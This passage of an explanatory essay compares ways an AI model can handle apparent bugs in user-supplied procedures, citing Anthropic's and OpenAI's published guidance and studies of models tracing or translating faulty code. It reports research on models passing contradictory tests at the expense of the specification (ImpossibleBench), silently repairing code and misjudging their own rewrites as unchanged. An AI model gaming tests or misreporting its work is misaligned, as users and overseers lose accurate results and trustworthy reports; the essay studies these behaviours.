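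The user could decide instead, as Interlisp's users did by choosing between the trusting and cautious modes. An author who writes "fix obvious typos without telling me" accepts silent fixes and some risk that the model will misjudge what is obvious. A more exact instruction leaves less to the model's judgement. CUPL, a teaching compiler that Cornell used before PL/C, assumed that a variable name that appeared only once was a misspelling of another name. That rule would correct "totl" but not change the limit of the scores loop, and an author who knew the rule could predict both results.

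## The case for running the procedure as written and reporting the defect

In run-and-report, the model carries out the stated steps, gives the result and describes the suspected defect, so the author can look at the defect before deciding whether to fix it. An author who writes "fix obvious typos without telling me" has to decide before seeing any mistake.

The teacher who wrote the scores routine knows what the average is for, and the model has noticed that the loop stops early. If the model answers 60, explains the problem and gives both possible corrections, the same reply works for four different teachers.

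| What the teacher had in mind | 60, no comment | 75, no comment | 60 with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all four scores | Wrong, with no warning | Right | The report gives 75 |
| Leave out a practice test | Wrong, with no warning | Wrong, with no warning | The report gives 80 |
| Count a voided test as zero | Right | Wrong, with no warning | Right, plus a false alarm |
| Find out why a student's record shows 60 | Right, but no cause given | Hides the fault | Right, and the report names the cause |

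The case for reporting the defect assumes that the report is accurate and that the teacher reads it. This approach also keeps the main advantages of simply running the procedure as written. The result is still evidence about the procedure, software that relies on the old behaviour still works, and anyone can check the answer by hand.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. One passage comes close to endorsing run-and-report. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices others, it should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" them, because the user probably wants the whole program to work. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way.

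Anthropic also wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several, so giving only one may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. By this standard, answering 60 without comment looks too literal, and answering 75 without explanation looks too liberal.

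Claude should give operators, Anthropic's term for companies that build products on Claude, the benefit of the doubt when their instructions seem odd, but less of it the more harm an instruction could do. For example, if an airline told a new customer service employee never to discuss the weather, the employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would follow the instruction. Claude should do the same. This supports carrying out a step such as the clinic's second insurance check, which has a plausible purpose. It gives less support to running a loop that skips a score, because it is hard to think of a business reason for adding three numbers and dividing by four.

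### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example about a buggy function called find_minimum, which should return the smallest number in a list. The function starts with 0 as its smallest value so far and replaces it only when it finds a smaller number. Given 3, 5 and 8, it returns 0, which isn't in the list.

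In the example, a developer asks the model to add type labels, which state what kind of value each variable holds, and to output only the modified code. The approved answer adds the labels, leaves the bug alone and doesn't mention it. OpenAI marks another answer as a violation because it changes the starting value to infinity, even though that change would make the function work. So OpenAI objects to the repair because the developer didn't request it, whether or not it is correct.

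The same request then comes from a person in a chat. The approved answer is the editing equivalent of run-and-report. It again leaves the bug in place, but now adds a note that the function may return 0 if every number in the list is positive, and suggests starting from the first item instead.

But when a user asks a model to carry out a procedure, the steps are instructions, whereas code that the model is adding labels to is material to work on. OpenAI has separate rules for instructions. Under one of them, an instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects it is mistaken (the user might have left out a "not", for example), and models should typically ignore instructions that don't apply. This rule favours repair if the limit of the scores loop counts as an instruction of this kind, but it gives no clear answer if the whole routine counts as a single instruction.

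By default, OpenAI wants models to tell the user about any action that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, and not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. This counts against fixing the pseudocode silently, and against running it as written without mentioning a serious problem the model has noticed. Only an explicit instruction can override this default, and "fix obvious typos without telling me" would probably qualify.

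A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a rewritten edition, dated 29 October 2026, with five core values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this means understanding what people intend and value rather than simply following instructions literally.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage from the new edition that criticises models at both extremes. According to the passage, a model that only follows instructions literally is least useful in cases its users didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. The second criticism fits silent repair better than a repair the model announces, because it describes a model that decides "privately".

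An example in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) supports that reading. A model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them.

Both companies are describing goals that their models don't always meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of current behaviour. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution.

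### Where the two companies agree, and what they leave open

Both companies want models to work out what the user is trying to achieve, to mention problems they notice, and to ask when a wrong guess would have serious consequences or the request is truly unclear. When it isn't obvious whether a person or a program will read the reply, both tell the model to assume a person.

Anthropic's passage about other bugs and OpenAI's find_minimum example don't settle what to do with the scores routine, because in both the user is going to keep the code. The model can leave a bug in place there because the user can fix it later. Someone who asks for an average wants a number now, and the model has to decide whether to put 60 or 75 first. Guidance that favours inferring intent supports 75, while guidance against unrequested changes supports 60. Both support telling the user about the problem, so the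 case against staying silent is clearer than the case for either number.

### What a useful report contains

A defect report has to let the author decide without working through the whole procedure again. It needs five things:

- where the suspected defect is, by line number or by quoting the step
- why it looks wrong
- what difference it makes to the result
- what to change, with the result of each plausible correction
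- how confident the model is that the author didn't intend it

For the scores routine, the whole reply could read:

> The result is 60. Line 2 stops before the last score, but line 4 divides by the total number of scores. Changing the limit in line 2 to `length(scores)` would average all four and give 75. Dividing by `length(scores) - 1` in line 4 would average all but the last and give 80. I think you probably wanted all four, but nothing in the routine confirms it. If the last score should count as zero, 60 is correct.

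This reply separates a fact from a guess. Anyone can check that the loop skips the last score, but the model can only infer that the author didn't mean it to, so it should express doubt about the author's intent. Writing "Line 2 may skip the last score" would wrongly cast doubt on the fact. OpenAI recommends expressing doubt with ordinary phrases such as "I think", and advises against percentages unless the user asks for them.

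It is easy to leave out the defect's effect on the result, but the author needs it to judge whether the problem matters. For example, someone using the routine once could ignore the defect if the last score happened to be 0. If the model is writing a program for later use, there may be no result yet, so it should report which inputs will cause trouble, such as the lists of positive numbers mentioned in the find_minimum note.

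OpenAI suggests that a model with a lot to disclose about side effects should put the main points first and offer the details on request. The same approach would suit a report on a procedure with several defects. If a rough procedure had six typos and one doubtful loop, the model could cover the typos in a sentence and spend the rest of the report on the loop.

### Giving both results

A variant of run-and-report gives the as-written and corrected results equal prominence, for example "60 as written, or 75 if the last score counts". The user can then pick one without another exchange. This works well when the calculation takes little work and there are only a few plausible readings.

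Giving a result for every possible version of the procedure soon becomes impractical as the number of defects grows. If a procedure has *k* independent suspected defects, each with one plausible correction, there are 2^*k* possible versions. Three defects give eight results and six give 64. The model could instead give the result of the procedure as written and the result with its preferred corrections, and describe how each correction changes the answer.

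An agent also can't give both results when the procedure acts on the world. It can calculate two averages, but it can't both send a letter to a student's parents and not send it. For the letter, it can only describe what each version would do and let the user choose.

### When a program reads the answer

Even when a program expects only a number, the model may be able to put the report somewhere the program won't trip over it.

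If the output is code, the report can go in a comment, which doesn't change how the code runs. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for a Python function to be rewritten in JavaScript and wants only valid code back. The approved answer begins with a comment explaining that the code is for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The find_minimum request had a similar restriction, yet its approved answer has no comment about the bug. Perhaps this is because the Node.js comment describes an assumption the model made, while the bug was already in the developer's code. But a programmer who opened the file later would probably find a comment about the bug more useful than one about Node.js.

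If the output is data, the developer can add a field for warnings:

```
{"result": 60,
 "warnings": ["Line 2 skips the last score, but line 4 counts it."]}
```

The developer has to plan for defect reports, because a program that accepts only a number can't handle a warning. The developer could also give the model a separate tool that writes defect reports to a log. OpenAI describes a similar setup, in which an application accepts only tool calls and the developer has given the model a tool for asking the user questions.

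The report also has to reach someone who can correct the procedure. Anthropic tells Claude to assume that operators aren't reading along live and that users may have no access to the instructions operators gave it. If a clinic's chatbot tells a patient that step 6 repeats step 4, the patient can't do much about it, and the clinic can correct it only if someone reads the log.

A model can't run the procedure and report the defect if it has nowhere to put the report. For editing tasks whose output goes to a program, OpenAI's October 2025 guidance is to follow the instructions without comment. A developer who wants to hear about defects therefore has to provide a place to report them.

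### A test with a way to report

*ImpossibleBench*, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini released in October 2025, shows how much models' behavior can change when they have an approved way to report a problem. The researchers took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification, so any program that passed the tests violated the specification. The pass rate therefore measured how often a model put passing the tests ahead of following the specification.

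Prompts that asked the models to identify flawed tests reduced violations, though how much depended on the wording. The researchers also tried letting the models flag a task for a human. This cut GPT-5's violation rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Many of the violations by GPT-5 and o3 therefore seem to have depended on the models having no accepted way to report the contradiction. Developers who want defect reports can give the model an explicit way to make them, though the result for Claude Opus 4.1 shows that this may not be enough. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

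Flagging a task in the experiment ended it, so the models couldn't follow the specification, hand in the program and also describe the conflict, as they would under run-and-report. The contradictions were also deliberate, so a flag was always justified. We therefore can't tell from the violation rates how often a model that can flag tasks would interrupt a sound procedure.

The source of the conflict was also different. The models had a written specification and tests that disagreed with it. The scores routine has no separate specification, so the model has to infer the author's purpose from the same text that contains the suspected mistake.

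### Reports that nobody reads

People stop paying attention when they get too many warnings. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. Too many defect reports could similarly train users to ignore them.

Programmers have long had this problem with static analysis tools, which look for likely mistakes in code without running it. *Software Engineering at Google* describes judging these tools by what programmers do with the warnings. It calls a warning an effective false positive if the programmer takes no positive action after seeing it. Even a correct warning can count as one, perhaps because it is confusing or the problem is too minor to fix. Google wants new checks in its main analysis system to keep effective false positives below 10 percent.

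That standard is demanding for a model that reports suspected defects in other people's procedures. Whether models can meet it depends on how well they distinguish real mistakes from intended oddities. A model that can't do this reliably should report fewer suspected defects and prioritize those that would change the result.

Repeated reports are easier to deal with. A company that runs a faulty procedure every night would get 365 copies of the same report in a year. The surrounding software could show the report once and then hide it until someone changes the procedure. If the step is intentional, the author could add a note saying so to the procedure, so that later runs don't report it again.

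These remedies make reports less of a nuisance, but some users will still read only the number. For them, reporting the defect has the same result as running the procedure as written without a report. For example, a teacher who wanted all four scores included would still come away with 60.

### Reports that come too late

A report can't undo an action. If an agent ran the audiobook skill as written, joining the recordings and deleting the originals, and then reported the unexpected deletion, it would be honest, but the user's only copy would be gone.

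Here the report has to come before the doubtful step. OpenAI says when a user may have made a mistake, the model should lean towards asking before any action that could do harm. It also recommends backups, trial runs and actions that are easy to reverse. In one example, a user asks a model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the approved answer, the model offers to list the newsletters first and archive the emails instead of deleting them. An agent running the audiobook skill could likewise join the recordings, keep the originals and ask whether to delete them.

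Defenders of run-and-report can accept asking first, since it also leaves the decision with the user. But asking causes delay, which matters if an agent reaches the doubtful step when nobody is there to answer. A user may prefer to accept the risk of proceeding. As thezvi notes, the October 2026 edition changed the control of side effects from a rule nobody could override to a default that users can explicitly override.

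When the output is a program, a user may also copy the code into a project and leave the report behind in the chat, so the next programmer gets no warning of the bug. A comment beside the faulty line would prevent this, as long as later programmers keep it.

### The case for repairing and reporting

Fixing the defect and reporting the fix is the strongest alternative to running the procedure as written and reporting the defect, because it avoids the main objection to silent repair and gives many users what they want sooner. The model still tells the user what it noticed, and the user still makes the final decision.

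Run-and-report and repair-and-report can give the user the same facts. "60, or 75 if you wanted all four scores" and "75, or 60 if you follow the steps exactly" differ only in which number comes first. The order matters to people who stop reading after the first number. Suppose 70 percent of users who send the scores routine want 75, 20 percent want 80 and 10 percent want 60. Among those who read only the first number, repair-and-report gives 70 percent the number they want, compared with 10 percent for run-and-report. On these figures, a model that expects people to skip its reports should put its best guess at the intended answer first.

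The argument gets stronger when later steps depend on the faulty one. Suppose a school's procedure contains the "totl" typo and then signs up every student with an average below 50 for extra lessons. Running it as written gives every student an average of 0 and signs up the whole school. A report at the end would explain the mistake accurately, but only after the sign-ups. Repairing the typo and mentioning it would prevent the mistake, and hardly any author would object.

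Repair-and-report also fits much of the developers' guidance. Under OpenAI's October 2025 edition, models should make a safe guess where possible when the user's intent is unclear, and state their assumptions. In the job-offer example Infobae describes, the model may act on an inference as long as the user can see and correct it. Interlisp's DWIM system did much the same when it printed its spelling corrections.

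But the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If run-and-report puts the wrong number first, the author can trace that number line by line through their own text. With repair-and-report, the author has to rely on the model's account of what it changed, which can be inaccurate. Even an openly reported repair can mislead people, as it did the students who copied PL/C's wrong corrections into their programs. A repair also does more damage if someone is testing the procedure or other software relies on its faults, because a downstream program will use the number without reading the explanation.

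Repair-and-report therefore works best when the text leaves little doubt about the correction, as with "totl". A heading such as "Average of all the scores" would also be a good reason to put 75 first, unless the user was checking the routine. Without the heading, the model can only guess what most people want, while run-and-report at least starts from something the author wrote.

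## Whether models can run a faulty procedure faithfully

All of these policies depend on the model choosing which version of a procedure to run. But a model could try to follow the scores routine as written and still answer 75, because routines that average a whole list are far more common than routines that skip the last item. This silent repair would be unintended, so the model would have no deliberate correction to report.

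A slip like this would undermine any policy that depends on the result of running the routine as written. A model asked to run it as written would wrongly give 75 as the literal answer. A model using run-and-report could describe the short loop accurately and still give the wrong number.

No published experiment seems to have measured how often models run buggy pseudocode as written. Rahman and colleagues corrected any discrepancies they found while building their benchmark, in which models turn pseudocode into programs. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models had to predict the output of faulty programs written in ordinary programming languages.

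### Wrong programs, right answers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, collected plausible but incorrect programs that language models had written. They showed other models each program and an input, without the description of what the program was for, and asked for the output. The prompt told the models to follow the code even if it was incorrect or incomplete. One of its worked examples was a function called add_one that adds 2, so the right answer for 17 was 19.

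CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 did much worse when the bug affected the output. They frequently gave the output a correct program would have produced, sometimes more often than the output of the code they were shown. GPT-4 made this mistake much less often, but still did so on a sizable number of programs.

One of GPT-4's failures involved a function called intersperse, which should put a separator between neighbouring numbers in a list. With 8 as the separator, the list 5, 6, 3, 2 should become 5, 8, 6, 8, 3, 8, 2. GPT-4 saw a faulty version in Python, which does the following in the notation of the scores routine:

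```
output = empty list
for i from 2 to length(numbers):
    add numbers[i - 1] to output
    add separator to output
    add numbers[i] to output
return output
```

On each pass, the loop adds a number, the separator and the next number. The next pass starts by adding that second number again, so every number except the first and last appears twice.

| Pass | Items added | List so far | GPT-4's list |
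|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 8, 6 | 5, 8, 6 | 5, 8, 6 |
| 2 | 6, 8, 3 | 5, 8, 6, 6, 8, 3 | 5, 8, 6, 8, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 2 | 5, 8, 6, 6, 8, 3, 3, 8, 2 | 5, 8, 6, 8, 3, 8, 2 |

GPT-4 correctly stated that the second pass adds 6, 8 and 3, but then wrote a list with only one 6. Its final answer was what a correct program would have returned. Gu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the correct output influenced GPT-4, and it may simply have dropped a repeated number.

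Another of their examples looks more like a repair. A function for checking brackets began with a line that returned False if the text contained a closing bracket anywhere. Given "()", GPT-4 noted the closing bracket but decided that the line didn't apply because the bracket came after an opening one. The code has no such condition, though a sensible author would have wanted one.

### Changing one symbol

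The models in that experiment are several generations old. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, ran a cleaner test on ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. They took working Python programs and made one small change to each, such as replacing "<" with "<=", a plus with a minus, or a 1 with a 0. They kept only changes that altered the program's output but still let it run. Many off-by-one errors are changes of this kind.

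The researchers then counted how often a model gave the original program's output for the changed program, which they call reversion. The "familiar" programs in the table are common list functions, such as sorting and searching, written by GPT-4o. The "unfamiliar" ones are list programs the researchers generated at random from a small set of operations.

| Model | Original familiar programs: correct | Changed familiar programs: correct | Changed familiar programs: reversion | Changed unfamiliar programs: reversion |
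|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |

The older models' errors were heavily skewed towards the usual program rather than random. When DeepSeek-Coder 33B received the original familiar programs, it gave the changed version's output only 2.3 percent of the time. Its reversion rate on changed familiar programs rose with length, reaching 77 percent at around 15 lines.

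*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in older models. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B traced five standard sorting algorithms accurately, but their accuracy dropped significantly on slight variations that were neither longer nor more complex.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Their results suggest that reasoning models have been able to run short faulty programs almost perfectly since early 2025, and there is no obvious reason for newer ones to be worse. These results are the best available evidence that a current model can follow the scores routine as written.

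The Python task still differs from running buggy pseudocode. Python has exact rules, so the models never had to decide whether lists start at 0 or 1. The prompt also asked only for an output, while a user who supplies a procedure and wants a useful answer gives the model more reason to correct it.

### When plus means minus

A harder test contradicts the model's habits on almost every line. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, PLSemanticsBench. It gave models a program in a small C-like language and formal rules stating what each symbol does, then asked for the final values of the variables.

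In one version of the test, the rules swap the meanings of familiar operators. Plus means subtract and minus means add. Multiplication swaps with division, "greater than" with "less than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". Take two lines of code:

```
x = 7 + 2;
if (x > 3) { y = 1; } else { y = 0; }
```

Normally x is 9 and y is 1. Under the swapped rules x is 5, and the condition tests whether 5 is less than 3. It isn't, so y is 0. A model that applies the normal rules at either step can get the wrong answer.

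A second version replaces the operators and keywords with characters from Caucasian Albanian, a rare historical script, and defines them in the rules. The model has as many definitions to follow but no old meanings to override. These are the results for four of the 11 models on short human-written programs, using one of the benchmark's two ways of stating the rules.

| Model | Normal meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
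|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Swapping familiar symbols lowered most models' scores much more than introducing new ones did, so the old meanings seem to have been a large part of the problem. Difficulty reading the rules can't explain much of the drop, because most models scored close to 100 percent when asked to match rules with plain descriptions. Thimmaiah and colleagues report drops of as much as 40 to 60 percentage points, though some were larger. DS-Qwen 32B fell from 95 percent to 3 percent with the other way of stating the rules.

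Telling weaker models to reason step by step didn't help when meanings were swapped. It raised Qwen2.5 32B's score from 29 to 77 percent under normal meanings, but the model still scored only 8 percent under swapped ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a model can override its habits on short programs, but it struggled on computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. On those, its accuracy fell from 69 percent with normal meanings to 26 percent with swapped ones, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 51 to 14 percent.

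These results probably overstate the risk for buggy pseudocode, because a typical bug affects one line, while swapping operators affects every line that uses them. The researchers had also replaced the variable names in the human-written programs with random strings, so the models had few clues about each program's purpose and were reverting to the usual meaning of a symbol rather than to what the programmer intended. The results still show that a model can understand a written rule and fail to apply it.

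In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) wondered whether the original tasks were too long. Their version has the model predict only whether a program will finish or stop with an error and, if it stops, which rule it breaks. They made each faulty program by adding one of five errors to a working one, such as dividing by zero or using a variable before declaring it.

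Even on this simpler task, open models for coding and reasoning relied on what they had learned in training. They did especially badly when the rules changed the symbols' meanings, and they got worse as programs became more complex. If "/" and "*" swap meanings, "8 / 0" is a valid multiplication and "8 * 0" is a division by zero, so a model using the usual meanings would stop at the wrong line.

This matters when a step cannot run at all. A model following the procedure literally should stop there and name the failed step, but one that expects the program to work may miss the failure and carry on. The study covered only open models, and the strongest commercial models may do better.

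### Long procedures bring ordinary slips

Models also make mistakes on procedures with no defects or unusual rules. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models numbered lists of simple sums, each using the results of earlier steps. The models had to carry out the steps exactly, without a calculator or other tools. On average, they answered 63 percent of the 5-step procedures correctly and 20 percent of the 95-step ones.

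When steps could use results from up to seven steps back, rather than only the most recent ones, average accuracy fell another 24 points. Pseudocode often has this structure, since a variable set near the top may not be used until the last line.

The averages hide a great deal of variation. If every step had the same independent chance *p* of being right, a score of 63 percent on 5 steps would imply

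*p* = 0.63^(1/5) ≈ 0.91

and the models would then get 0.91^95 of the long procedures right, which is roughly one in 8,000. They actually got one in five. Some models and some kinds of arithmetic must therefore have held up much better than others. Addition and subtraction went far better than multiplication and division, which produced some enormous numbers. Some of the decline also came from models giving no readable answer, which became about 25 points more common between the shortest and longest procedures.

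Panda and colleagues didn't plant any bugs, so none of these errors were repairs, but such errors make repairs harder to recognise. A model that answers 75 for the scores routine has probably repaired it, because an obvious correction gives 75, while a model that answers 62 has probably just added wrongly. With a long procedure, a user would need the output of each plausible correction to tell a repair from a mistake.

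### Faults that disappear in translation

When the user wants a program they can keep, the model has to rewrite the procedure instead of tracing it. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Purnachandra Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) tested how well models preserve behaviour when updating code from Python 2 to Python 3. They gave 11 models 60 short snippets, each with three different prompts, for a total of 1,980 calls.

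A third of the snippets were semantic traps, old code whose natural modern version behaves differently. Another third needed only simple changes to syntax or function names. The rest were controls, such as a function returning a + b, that work identically in both versions of the language. The models changed the behaviour of 39.7 percent of the semantic traps, 12.7 percent of the syntax snippets and 7.0 percent of the controls.

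The rate for semantic traps ranged from 15 percent for the two best models to 65 percent for the worst. Two models made 40 of the 46 changes to the controls, while six made none. So most of the models could leave simple code alone but still made changes when the old and new languages differed.

Division caused the most trouble. Python 2 rounds down when it divides one whole number by another, so 241 / 4 gives 60 in Python 2 but 60.25 in Python 3. A model that copies the line unchanged into Python 3 therefore changes what the program does. To keep the old behaviour, it has to change "/" to "//".

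This kind of behaviour drift follows the modern meaning of the symbol and isn't always a repair. Someone calculating an average might prefer 60.25, so the drift happens to improve that program. But if the old program used the result to pick an item from a list, Python 3 would stop with an error, because list positions must be whole numbers. In either case, the author's intent may have played no part in the model's output.

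The 39.7 percent drift rate for semantic traps also depends on a strict standard. The researchers counted a change from the whole number 2 to the decimal 2.0 as drift because some programs treat them differently. Ignoring that distinction would lower the rate to about 26.7 percent.

After each rewrite, the researchers showed the same model the old and new code and asked whether the behaviour was the same. They didn't mention that the model had written the new version. Of the 262 semantic traps whose behaviour had changed, the models said 83, or 31.7 percent, still behaved the same. Six of the 11 models caught all of their own semantic drift, and one caught none of it.

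That last model sometimes explained the problem correctly but missed its consequence. In one review it said that "/" rounds down in Python 2 but not in Python 3, then concluded that the behaviour was the same because both versions used the same operator. GPT-4 had made a similar mistake with intersperse, describing the right operation but writing the wrong list.

Translation can remove real bugs as well. In round-trip translation, a model converts a program into another language and then converts it back. If a C program is missing a semicolon, translating it into Python removes the error, because Python doesn't need one. The model would then normally include the semicolon when translating back to C, without trying to fix the bug.

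*Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) describes a repair system that works partly by translating a faulty program into another language, trying to repair it there and translating the result back. Most compilation errors disappeared or turned into other errors during translation.

Logic errors survived translation much more often. Of 4,318 programs that ran but gave wrong answers, 3,881 (90 percent) still did so after translation. Some of the other 437 had lost their bugs, though others may have started to crash. A program that still gives wrong answers may be wrong in a new way, so the 90 percent doesn't measure how often translation preserved the original bug exactly.

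This suggests that a model translating pseudocode into a program is much more likely to fix a typo than a faulty loop limit. Fixing typos is convenient for a user who wants a working program, but it would be a nuisance for a teacher who asked for an exact translation to see whether a student's pseudocode would run.

### Models can also copy mistakes

Models don't always drift towards the correct version. In code completion, a model continues a program from its opening lines, which may contain a bug. If a file contains the scores routine and a programmer asks for a similar one for homework marks, the model may well copy its short loop.

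Gu and colleagues cite work by Dinh and colleagues showing that models failed at completing code with bugs in it. Models therefore don't reliably work around a bug, but the result doesn't establish how often they copy one, because a failed completion could contain the original bug or a new one.

Models can also follow a bad instruction too readily. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* gives models misleading instructions that sound like a senior developer's and attribute the bug to a real line of code that didn't cause it. The paper calls the models' response blind obedience, and its title describes the meaning of the resulting code as collapsing beyond recovery.

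A developer therefore can't assume that a model will always make the same kind of error. The same model might correct a strange loop when predicting its output but reproduce it when extending the program.

### What might decide between repairing and copying

None of these researchers set out to find what makes a model repair a mistake in one case and copy it in another, so the following explanation is an interpretation of their results.

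Models learn which text is likely to follow other text, which could explain both why they silently fix bugs and why they repeat them. If a routine looks like an ordinary average, the most likely output is the ordinary average, even if one symbol makes the routine compute something else. But if the task is to add code to a file that contains a bug, the most likely next lines resemble the ones already there.

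The gap between familiar and unfamiliar programs supports this. DeepSeek-Coder 33B reverted on 54 percent of the changed familiar functions but only 7.6 percent of the changed unfamiliar programs. An unfamiliar program has no well-known correct version for the model to fall back on. By this reasoning, the scores routine carries more risk than the clinic's procedure for checking insurance twice, because far more programmers have written code to compute an average than a procedure like the clinic's.

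Names and comments probably matter too. In another example from Gu and colleagues, GPT-4 relied on the comments in a search function instead of following the code. A heading such as "Average of all the scores" could have the same effect. It is good evidence of what the author wanted, which helps a model repair the procedure deliberately but may make it less reliable at running the procedure as written.

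Careful reasoning seems to weaken models' pull toward the familiar version of a program without removing it. Yang and colleagues also showed models the original and changed versions of a program together and asked them to predict the output of whichever one they were more confident about. With familiar functions, o3-mini picked the original 97.4 percent of the time, apparently because it still found that version easier. Yet it predicted the output of the changed versions almost perfectly when it had to.

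Researchers could test this explanation by writing the scores routine with its heading, without it, and with meaningless names in place of "total" and "scores", then comparing how often models answer 75 when told to follow the steps exactly. If the explanation is right, models should make the most unintended repairs when the heading is present and the fewest when the names are meaningless. Researchers could also vary whether the prompt asks for a literal run, since a model that answers 75 without that instruction may be repairing the routine on purpose.

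### Running the code with a tool

Many models can now write a program and run it with a tool instead of working out the result themselves. If the user supplies real code, this removes most of the problem, because an interpreter applies "<=" exactly as written, regardless of how averages are usually computed. Length also matters much less, since a computer can add 95 numbers as reliably as five. The model still has to pass on the code unchanged and report the output accurately.

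Pseudocode benefits less because no interpreter can run it directly. The model has to translate it first, and the result depends on the translation. Here are three ways to write the loop from the scores routine in Python, where list indexes start at 0 and a range excludes its upper limit. Each line would go between the line that sets the total to 0 and the line that divides it by the number of scores.

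| Python version | Result for 80, 90, 70, 60 |
|---|---|
| `for i in range(1, len(scores)): total += scores[i - 1]` | 60 |
| `for i in range(1, len(scores) - 1): total += scores[i]` | 40 |
| `total = sum(scores)` | 75 |

All three versions run without raising an error, but only the top one is faithful. It drops the "- 1" from the loop limit but adds one elsewhere. The middle version copies the symbols but changes their meaning, much as the models did with Python 2 division. The bottom version is how a Python programmer would naturally write an average, and it silently fixes the bug.

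Error messages can also lead a model to repair the code. If the loop's limit were length plus 1, a faithful translation would stop with an error. A model that usually fixes its programs until they run might lower the limit, try again, and report the second result. The user would learn of the defect only if the model mentioned the failed run.

An interpreter can't run some steps. An agent following a clinic's procedure may have to decide whether a patient's letter counts as proof of insurance, which can't be reduced to a short program. The model has to carry out the step itself, with the same risk of doing what such procedures usually require instead of following this one as written.

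For a calculation, the model can check its translation by tracing the pseudocode by hand on a small input and comparing the result with the program's output. The written and corrected versions must give different answers on that input. A list of four scores ending in 60 would work and is short enough for a reasoning model to trace accurately. If the trace gives 60 and the program gives 75, the model has probably repaired the loop while translating it.

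## How well models tell real defects from intended oddities

Even a model that can run any procedure exactly as written has to notice a suspected defect before it can repair or report it. It may miss a real defect, or mistake a step the author intended for one.

### How often a suspicion is right

How far to trust a model's suspicion depends on three rates:

- the base rate, *b*, is the share of procedures that contain a real defect
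- the hit rate, *h*, is the share of faulty procedures in which the model suspects a defect
- the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound procedures in which the model suspects a defect

Faulty procedures that raise a suspicion make up *b* × *h* of the total, and sound ones that raise a suspicion make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. The probability that a suspected defect is real is therefore

*b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

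Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of procedures are faulty, the hit rate is 80 percent and the false-alarm rate is 10 percent. Out of 1,000 procedures, the model catches 80 of the 100 faulty ones and wrongly classifies 90 of the 900 sound ones as faulty. Only 80 of the 170 procedures it classifies as faulty, or 47 percent, have real defects. If the false-alarm rate drops to 1 percent, false alarms fall from 90 to nine, and the share with real defects rises to 90 percent.

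Catching more faulty procedures helps much less than raising fewer false alarms. If the model caught all 100 faulty procedures but still raised 90 false alarms, only 53 percent of the procedures it flagged would be faulty.

With a 10 percent false-alarm rate, a model that silently repaired everything it suspected would change 90 sound procedures and fix at most 80 faulty ones, or fewer if it spotted a real defect but chose the wrong correction. Under run-and-report, the 90 sound procedures would still give the right results, but more than half of the reports would be false alarms. The model's false-alarm rate would have to be just under 1 percent to keep false alarms under Google's limit of 10 percent of warnings.

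The share of reported defects that are real also depends on how common defects are. Zhang and colleagues confirmed defects in 46 percent of the agent skills they examined. At that rate, if a model had the original 80 percent hit rate and 10 percent false-alarm rate, its defect reports would be right 87 percent of the time. If only one procedure in 100 were faulty, they would be right about 7 percent of the time.

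*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently stopped paying people for finding security flaws in it after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent. That figure isn't a fair measure of models' accuracy, because the prospect of money encourages people to submit doubtful reports.

### Flaws that models mention only when asked

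Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested 15 models on PCBench, a benchmark built from 1,200 maths problems at three levels of difficulty. They put one of four kinds of flaw into each problem:

- a statement that contradicts another statement in the problem
- a false conclusion that contradicts the statements it should follow from
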